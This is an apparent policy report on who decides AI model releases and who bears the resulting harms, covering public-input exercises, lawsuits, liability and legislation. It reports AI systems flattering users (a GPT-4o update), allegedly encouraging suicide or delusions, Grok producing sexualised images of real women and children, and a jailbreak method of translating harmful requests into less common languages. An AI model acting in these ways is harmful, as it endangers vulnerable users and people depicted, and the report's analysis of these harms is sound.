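Companies are trying to influence the same politicians. By July, Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that none of it be spent on electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic favours more regulation than many of its competitors, but voters have no comparable way to be heard between elections.

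Legislators can also lose what they voted for, as New York's did when later amendments removed their ban on unreasonably risky models.

Public consultations invite people to comment on a government proposal before a rule is final. People need a proposal they can read, and the White House never provided one for its August framework. Britain has promised a consultation on the details of its new cyber powers, so people there may be able to comment on when officials can investigate a developer. Even then, they would be commenting on general rules, and ministers could reject their comments.

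### What companies have asked the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than polls by asking members of the public how a model should behave. These were the main exercises:

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | About 1,000 US adults, recruited to match the population | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot | Two research models, and later one principle for Claude |
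| OpenAI's grants (2023) | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built and tested ways to collect public views | No model directly; OpenAI set up a team |
| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Ranked possible replies to sensitive requests | Parts of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour |
| Anthropic Public Record (2026) | 51,993 people in the US, from YouGov's panel | Answered a survey | No reported change to a model |

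#### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model learns to follow when choosing between possible answers. Anthropic's employees had put this list together, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked ordinary Americans to produce another.

The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers kept only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that in trials without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the exercise workable but excluded people who might be affected by AI without following the news about it.

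Participants voted on short statements such as "AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered out of scope.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers chose among the remaining statements. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and they included statements that scored at least about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one agreed, the score was 0.76 and the statement passed. If only 50% of the smaller group agreed, the score fell to about 0.48 and the statement failed, even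 though roughly 79% of all participants would have supported it. This method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also excludes most of the questions that divide people. For example, statements for and against putting the common good above individual liberty both failed.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that were identical except for their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans in every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

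Both were research models. Anthropic later said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which millions of people could use.

The moderators also removed a statement that began "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". This was an opinion about who should have access to a model, which the exercise did not accommodate.

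#### OpenAI's grants and its study of model behaviour

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods for setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found opinions shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

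One team got Democrats, Republicans and independents to agree on guidelines for how a chatbot should handle disputed subjects, including vaccines, with more than 72% support in each group. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI then formed a team to feed public views into its models. In 2025 the team recruited people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and gave each person between 5 and 20 sensitive requests, each with four possible replies. People ranked the replies and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and conspiracy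 theories.

OpenAI then decided through an internal review which changes to make. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt two other changes that participants had supported. It rejected allowing more political content tailored to particular people, which it thought could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, pending more research.

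OpenAI had a fair reason to be careful, because participants had judged single replies without considering wider effects, such as children getting hold of erotica. But OpenAI had designed the study that way, and a company that asks narrow questions can always give that narrowness as a reason not to follow the answers.

In January 2026 OpenAI published the reasons that participants had given. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned them into criteria for judging replies and tested them on 982 people, most of whom had been in the original study. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria just over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria are useful for spotting where a model annoys people, but they are far from a popular mandate for any one way of behaving.

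### Did any of these exercises decide a release?

The evidence mostly suggests that the public has influenced how models behave, but not whether, when or to whom companies release them. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that public feedback goes into the Model Spec, while the separate Preparedness Framework deals with severe risks. Even for the Model Spec, staff from across the company approve the final changes.

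The public came closest to having a say in June 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project asked people which AI risks mattered most to them. Participants compared pairs of statements about what they wanted from AI safety, and could add their own concerns. The question was important because a company's list of risks largely determines what can delay a launch. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as a "committed audience", but being an audience did not oblige OpenAI to act on participants' concerns. Public concern is not among the five criteria that OpenAI now uses to decide which risks to track.

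The erotica decision is a more revealing case because it involved a release. Participants had supported allowing erotica, and OpenAI had said not yet. Two months later, in October 2025, Altman announced that it was coming, amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that the company was backing away by March 2026, after it had trouble filtering out references to incest and bestiality in testing, and because business tools offered clearer revenue. OpenAI did not consult the participants again before either change.

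Anthropic's later work hasn't changed this. When it published the Public Record, it pointed to its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and a government power to block dangerous deployments. These would meet some of the public's requests, but Anthropic did not say the survey had led to them. *Inviting hard questions* (2026) asked the public for its hardest questions about AI, and in it Anthropic promised to report publicly on what it was doing about them. That promise is useful because it makes it easier to criticise Anthropic if it does nothing, but the company still chooses what to do.

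### Press attention, protest and refusing to use a product

Complaints after a launch have had quicker results than any of the exercises. Within days, they helped to end Meta's Galactica demonstration and an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In both cases, users could easily show the fault in a screenshot, and the company could switch the service off. The press has much less to report when a harm is slow or people suffer it in private, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model in response to complaints.

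Companies find it easier to withstand criticism of a general policy. Developers carried on despite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. When campaigners and the investor Mark Cuban attacked the erotica plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He was defending adults' freedom to choose, but OpenAI is equally unelected when it decides what to forbid.

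People can also choose not to use a product. One person leaving makes no difference to a service with 900 million weekly users, and that person may still deal with a bank or an employer that uses the same model. Large groups of customers do have influence. If the reports about the erotica plan are right, falling use helped start it and the prospect of selling to businesses helped end it. But customers have this influence in proportion to what they spend, and people who are harmed by a model they never use have none.

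Users also influence models without trying to. Their ratings helped train the GPT-4o update, and the approval of a small trial group helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The people in that group came closer to deciding a release than anyone who took part in the public-input exercises, probably without knowing it. They had only shown which replies they liked, and nobody had asked them whether a more flattering version of ChatGPT should be released to half a billion people.

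## Who bears the harms left unresolved at release, and who pays for them?

OpenAI stood to gain if half a billion people kept using the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it could expect to pay for only a small part of any harm to them. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that a business imposes on other people without paying for it, such as the damage from factory smoke.

### When a release pays for the developer but not for society

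A developer that thinks only about money will release a model if

*B* > *s* × *H*

- *B* is what the developer gains by releasing the model now instead of waiting, such as revenue and new customers.
- *H* is the expected harm to everyone: the cost of each possible harm times its probability, all added up.
- *s* is the share of *H* that the developer expects to pay, through compensation, fines and lost business. It runs from 0 to 1.

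For society as a whole, release is worthwhile if

*B* + *U* > *H*

where *U* is the benefit to everyone else, mainly users who get more from the model than they pay for it.

Here are two invented cases, with money in millions of dollars:

| | Companion chatbot | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain (*B*) | 200 | 50 |
| Everyone else's benefit (*U*) | 300 | 600 |
| Expected harm (*H*) | 1,000 | 300 |
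| Share the developer pays (*s*) | 10% | 20% |
| Developer's result if it releases | 200 − 100 = +100 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Society's result if it releases | 500 − 1,000 = −500 | 650 − 300 = +350 |

The developer releases the chatbot, which leaves society $500 million worse off, and holds back the medical model, which would have left society $350 million better off.

In this simple model, a developer decides as society would if it pays the same share of the harm as it collects of the benefits, or *s* = *B* / (*B* + *U*). That share is 40% for the chatbot and about 8% for the medical model. Making developers pay for all the harm they do would stop the chatbot, but it would make the medical developer even less likely to release, because it would face a bill of $300 million against a gain of $50 million.

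This rule leads to the right release decisions but not to a fair result. The chatbot would stay private, because its developer would have to pay $400 million to gain $200 million. The medical model would be released, but people who may not have benefited from it would bear about 92% of its harm unless a government compensated them.

Developers decide whether to add a safeguard more often than whether to release at all. Suppose a filter costs $30 million and would prevent $200 million of harm. A developer that pays for only 10% of the harm would save $20 million by installing the filter, which is less than the filter costs, so it has a financial incentive not to install it. Companies also care about their reputations, and their staff have consciences, so this incentive puts pressure on developers but isn't enough to predict any one decision.

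### How a low rate becomes many people

A harm can be rare among users and still reach a great many people. About 0.15% of those who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, reported. That gives

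800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

By the same calculation, the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania come to about 560,000 people, and 0.15% seemed to have become unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

None of this shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many people think about suicide without using a chatbot. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered it in the past year. To find ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. ChatGPT could raise or lower the risk of suicide, since a chatbot may also comfort someone or persuade them to call a crisis line.

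The count is rough. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many people. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are at risk. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else will flag about 150 people, or 0.15% of users, and about 60 of those will be false alarms.

Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's published figures how many of the 1.2 million people a week received bad replies. In a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million would give 108,000 people a week, but OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail in them, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it published only an estimated 65% fall in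 bad replies, without the starting rate needed to work out how many were left.

### Evidence on who gets hurt

#### Minors and people in distress

The most serious accusations concern teenagers. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act, as Metz reported for Bloomberg.

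OpenAI's figure doesn't settle the matter, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give a dangerous reply. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was still working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its filters had sometimes missed content they should have blocked.

Other families have made similar claims. In North Carolina, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, saying that she had talked to its AI about suicidal thoughts for months and had used it at school (Love, 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*). In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures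 (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

All of these are allegations. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm, because some claims may be wrong and other families may never have read the conversations or found a lawyer.

#### Women and children in Grok's images

The evidence about Grok, xAI's chatbot, is much stronger because Grok posted its images publicly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

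*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported the New York Times' own count and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. AI Forensics published a third count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, and people checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million in nine days |
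| CCDH | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in all, including 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Analysis of more than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The totals differ partly because they are based on different definitions. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The 2% from AI Forensics isn't comparable with that estimate because it includes children in ordinary clothes and uses ages estimated by an AI model.

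Even the lowest count is well over a million images. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a fake sexual picture of herself. Nobody has measured how the images affected the people in them, but publishing such a picture of a woman without her permission wrongs her whatever the effects.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and tightened the rules again the following week. On 15 January, people could still open 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

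#### Speakers of less common languages

Safeguards have tended to work best in English. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. It complied with fewer than 1% of them in English, but an attacker who could try several less common languages, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, succeeded with 79%. An attacker's victims may speak any language, so this result is weak evidence about harm to Zulu speakers. Deng and colleagues came closer to measuring that kind of harm the same year. They found that questions in less common languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as questions in widely spoken ones. Both studies tested older models, and the gap may have narrowed since.

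In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that speech-recognition systems make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses such a system for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and could affect the case. Researchers have measured the error rates, but the effect on verdicts is an inference.

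#### Software maintainers and data workers

Much commercial software depends on open-source code whose maintainers are often unpaid. When someone uses a model to find flaws in that code, the maintainers have to check each report and fix any real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports looked like AI-generated nonsense and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

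Better models such as Claude Mythos Preview find real flaws, which benefits everyone who uses the software, but a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false report. If a small project received 500 genuine reports and each took three hours, they would take one person about nine months of full-time work. The company that ran the model would get the credit for finding the flaws, while a volunteer would have to fix them before an attacker found them too. Curl is a single project, so its figures can't show how heavy the burden is elsewhere.

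Safeguards can also harm the people who help build them. To train a filter for abusive text, OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The four workers it interviewed described lasting mental harm.

Four interviews can't show how common such harm is. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from social media moderation. In 2024 a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for the same company. They were suing over their working conditions and there was no comparison group, so the rate may not be typical.

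#### People who never chose to use AI

Two women allegedly harmed through someone else's use of ChatGPT could not have protected themselves by refusing to use it. Suzanne Adams was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been talking to the chatbot. The bank that acts as her executor alleges that ChatGPT accepted his delusions and built on them, including his belief that people were trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News. In another case, a woman says ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. A California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep his account locked for the time being, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

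Most people in this position face something less dramatic, such as an employer that screens job applications with a model. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *The Only Way is Ethics*, note that people who have a model used on them, such as migrants, often have little power over its design. They may not know that a model was involved, which makes the harm hard to measure and even harder to complain about. Raman and colleagues argue that AI rules mostly address acute harms and neglect those that spread thinly across society. Companies' lists of harms that can delay a release have the same bias.

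### The costs of not releasing

Withholding a model can harm people too. Some people who confide in ChatGPT at night have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would leave them to deal with suicidal thoughts alone. A trial published by Dartmouth College researchers in 2025 gives some idea of what they could lose. Among 210 adults with mental health problems, those who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. But the researchers had designed Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT.

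Limited release creates a different group of losers, such as the organisations outside Project Glasswing that had to do without Claude Mythos Preview.

Taking a model away can be worse than never releasing it, because people come to rely on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warned of this and recommended that developers agree on fallback systems with their customers in advance. It also described an emergency in which a company restricts access for everyone except users such as emergency services. When the government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company could not make such exceptions at first, and users of Fable 5 lost it for almost three weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many users were so upset that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some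 of the upset users had presumably become attached to the flattering manner that made GPT-4o risky.

People who suffer because a model stayed private can almost never sue. A patient whose treatment arrives a year late will not know which unreleased model might have sped it up. The developer counts only its own lost revenue, *B*, and ignores *U*, which pushes it towards too much caution. It also ignores most of *H*, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has good enough estimates of *U* and *H* to say which error is larger overall.

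Whether a delay does more good than harm depends heavily on its length. OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.6 came thirteen days late, so most users spent thirteen days without a slightly better model. A delay that short is worthwhile if it prevents even a few deaths. Banning a useful medical model for several years could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

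#### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

The Raines bring seven claims against OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). For strict product liability, they have to show that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, but not that OpenAI was careless. They do have to show carelessness for negligence. A wrongful death claim covers the family's own loss, and a "survival" claim covers what Adam could have sued for himself.

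Every claim they could rely on requires them to connect the product to his death, which may keep *s* low even when a product does real damage. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people in some group would die without a chatbot, and 15 die with it. The chatbot has caused five of the 15 deaths, so each family has only a one-in-three chance that theirs was among them. A civil court normally asks what is more likely than not, so if statistics were the only evidence, the developer would pay for none of the deaths. Chat records can give a family much better evidence, which is why both sides in the Raine case argue over what Adam's records show.

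The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

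Another defence is Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have rejected it for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

Garcia and other families settled with Character.ai and Google on undisclosed terms, so her case never reached a verdict. The courts dismissed four of the families' cases in October 2026. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

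On 12 October Character.ai filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It hopes to sell the business and will otherwise close the service. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its technology and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). If $20 million had to cover $200 million in claims, each claimant would get a tenth of what they were owed. The families who settled had claims against Google, a far richer company, as well as Character.ai. Someone who discovers an injury next year may have only the bankrupt company to sue.

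OpenAI can afford to fight in court for longer than the families suing it, but coordinating the cases makes each one cheaper for the family. A San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, is handling many of the Californian cases together, and in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead them for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The suits have already had some effect without a verdict. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and that warn parents if a child may be in distress.

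#### State and federal authorities

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe without good grounds, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

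A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so it avoids the hardest part of the Raines' case. But the penalties usually go to the state, so the people who were hurt may get nothing, even though the added cost improves the developer's incentives.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed a demand from the agency in the documents for its share sale. The FTC can order a company to change its practices. Getting money back for consumers is harder, because the Supreme Court removed the quickest legal route in 2021.

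#### Pirated books

The largest known payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books it had collected before releasing any of the models in question. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the company could lawfully train models on books but not keep a library of pirated copies. The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic paid $450 million on 19 August 2026 and owes another payment by September 2027.

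The authors had several advantages over the Raines. They could list every book, and they didn't have to show what each copy had cost them, because American copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work. For 500,000 books, that comes to between $375 million and $75 billion, and a company facing the upper figure has good reason to settle. The money covers how Anthropic obtained the books, but not the losses of a novelist whose readers switch to stories written by AI.

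#### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, once each member state has put it into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove and the claim is probably right, though the company can rebut the presumption. For a family trying to work out why a model gave a certain reply, these powers could matter more than the rule on carelessness.

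The directive lets people claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, and businesses can't use it at all. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free would therefore not be liable under it, though a company that builds the model into a paid product could still be.

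#### Insurance

In principle, insurance could improve on lawsuits. An insurer that charged less for a model with better safeguards would give the developer a reason to install them before anyone got hurt, and victims could collect even if the company failed. But if the premium is the same whatever the developer does, insurance weakens the incentive to install safeguards, because the insurer pays for the harm caused by leaving them out.

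Insurers are increasingly trying to avoid the risk altogether, a trend Jergler (2026) described in July in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By September, thousands of American businesses had general liability policies with a standard clause that excludes harm from generative AI (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Other policies don't mention AI, so nobody knows whether they cover harm from AI until there is a claim. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

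These exclusions mostly affect the businesses that use models. Suppose a small travel agency puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer sues over dangerous advice. If the agency's insurance policy excludes AI, it has to pay the claim itself or hope to recover the money from the developer. Sellers reports, citing Anthropic's share documents, that the company has promised to cover some losses of this kind without an upper limit. Such promises move costs back to the developer, but a business has to be important enough to the developer to get one in its contract.

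### Which losses come back to the developer

| Loss | Who can make the developer pay? | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A user's death or serious injury | The user or family | Proving the cause; a bankrupt developer |
| Harm by a user to someone else | The victim or family | The developer can blame the user |
| Fake sexual images | The person shown, or the state | Victims may not know, and one claim may be worth less than a lawyer costs |
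| Copying of books | Authors as a group | Lost future sales are much harder to claim |
| Maintainers' unpaid work | Probably nobody | No contract and no injury |
| Labellers' mental harm | The workers | Their employer is usually a contractor abroad |
| Small biases across millions of decisions | Rarely anyone | Each loss is small and hard to see |
| Help that never came because a model stayed private | Nobody | No one can identify who lost out |

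After a catastrophe, the cause might be easy to prove, but no company could pay for the damage. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. Even with a perfect court system, the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

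Insurance would not make up the shortfall. Sellers reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, and that its insurance had not even paid for the full book settlement. Losses above the insurers' limit would fall on the victims and any governments that helped them. The threat of having to pay afterwards is therefore weakest for the harms that developers' safety frameworks put first, and preventing those harms depends mainly on what developers and governments do before a release.

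## Was the wide release of language models a collective choice?

Many people harmed by a model never agreed to its release. A developer might answer that they did agree, in a sense, as members of a society that chose to have chatbots. If so, their losses resemble the noise from a road that voters wanted; otherwise, a few companies imposed those losses on everyone else.

### What makes a choice collective

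Suppose a town's drinking water contains fluoride, or its residents get fluoride some other way. This could have come about in several ways:

- The residents voted for it in a referendum, so everyone made the choice.
- The council or the water company decided, so somebody made the choice for everyone.
- Nearly every household buys fluoride toothpaste. The result is the sum of many private choices, and nobody decided it for the town.
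- The local rock has always put fluoride in the water, and nobody has ever asked whether to remove it. The town has failed to choose.

An elected council's decision can be a collective choice even if few residents took part, because voters gave the council its authority and can remove it. A water company that acts alone has no such authority, even if its decision is a good one. People often confuse the two when they say that "society" chose something.

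A collective, deliberate decision needs a body that the group has authorised, decent information about the consequences, and more than one real option. The people affected should also get a hearing and need some way to contest or reverse the decision. Few decisions fully meet all these conditions.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 met very few of the conditions for a collective choice. The public had not authorised OpenAI's executives to decide on its behalf, and even the company's board apparently found out afterwards. OpenAI published the chatbot's known faults on the day of the launch, when it was too late for outsiders to object. There were other options, such as reviewing each customer as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, but only OpenAI could choose among them. The launch was at least reversible, because OpenAI ran the service itself.

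A few people therefore made the launch decision for everyone. Anyone who argues that society chose the wide release of language models needs evidence other than that decision, such as what users and legislators did afterwards or the older rules that left the decision to companies.

### Does using a chatbot mean consenting to its release?

The argument from use has three premises:

1. People who freely use a product accept that it is available.
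2. More than a billion people use AI, mostly by choice.
3. When that many people accept something, society has chosen it.

The first two are roughly true, although some people use AI because an employer expects it. The third is much weaker, because users can accept risks only for themselves. The woman whose ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her had not accepted any risks.

Users also never get to choose the overall outcome. Suppose a teacher gives top marks to the best ten essays in a class of 30. Each student would gain a little by using a chatbot, but would prefer that nobody in the class used one. All 30 will probably use one. A survey would then show 100% adoption, even though all of them would vote for a ban, because each student could choose only whether to use a chatbot in a class where the others had one.

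*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains why individual consent works better in medicine than for new technology. The risks of a drug trial fall mostly on the patient who takes part. Some technologies are similar, such as sunscreen with nanoparticles, but a nuclear accident affects everyone nearby. Chatbots pose risks both to their users and to other people. A user who asks about a rash may get a wrong answer, and a criminal who uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers endangers its patients.

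Van de Poel's argument also limits what critics can demand. If every affected person had to consent, any one of them could veto a technology, however much good it did. And for a new technology, the information a sensible person would want before consenting may not exist yet. Critics can therefore object that nobody with authority to agree to ChatGPT on behalf of those affected did so, but not merely that some people never agreed to it.

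### Did legislatures choose by declining to act?

Legislatures have the authority to make this choice for the public. If legislators knew about the risks, could have restricted releases and decided not to, their inaction might count as permission. But no legislature could have considered ChatGPT before its launch, so their inaction before then was not a decision to allow it. Two later decisions, one in California and one in the US Senate, are better evidence.

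#### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and made developers submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Chamber of Commerce was among the organisations that had urged him to do so, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

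This is hard to read as a decision to leave releases alone, because the elected legislature had voted to regulate them. But the governor's veto is also a legitimate part of lawmaking, so his reasons matter. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting.

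But he accepted that the state should find another way to regulate AI companies. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers but still relies on a computation threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, much as he had warned in his veto message.

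#### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. He put it in a large budget bill and tied it to federal money for internet access. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes an early version that involved $500 million of new grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a later version put the whole $42 billion internet-access programme at risk for states that enforced their AI laws.

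The moratorium was a top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Senate removed the moratorium from the tax bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

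The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. They voted during a 27-hour session on amendments, after a compromise between Cruz and another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, had collapsed, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had championed, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, MeriTalk reported. Some Republicans mainly wanted to protect their own states' laws and internet grants (Axios, 2025). Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples of what states should be free to regulate.

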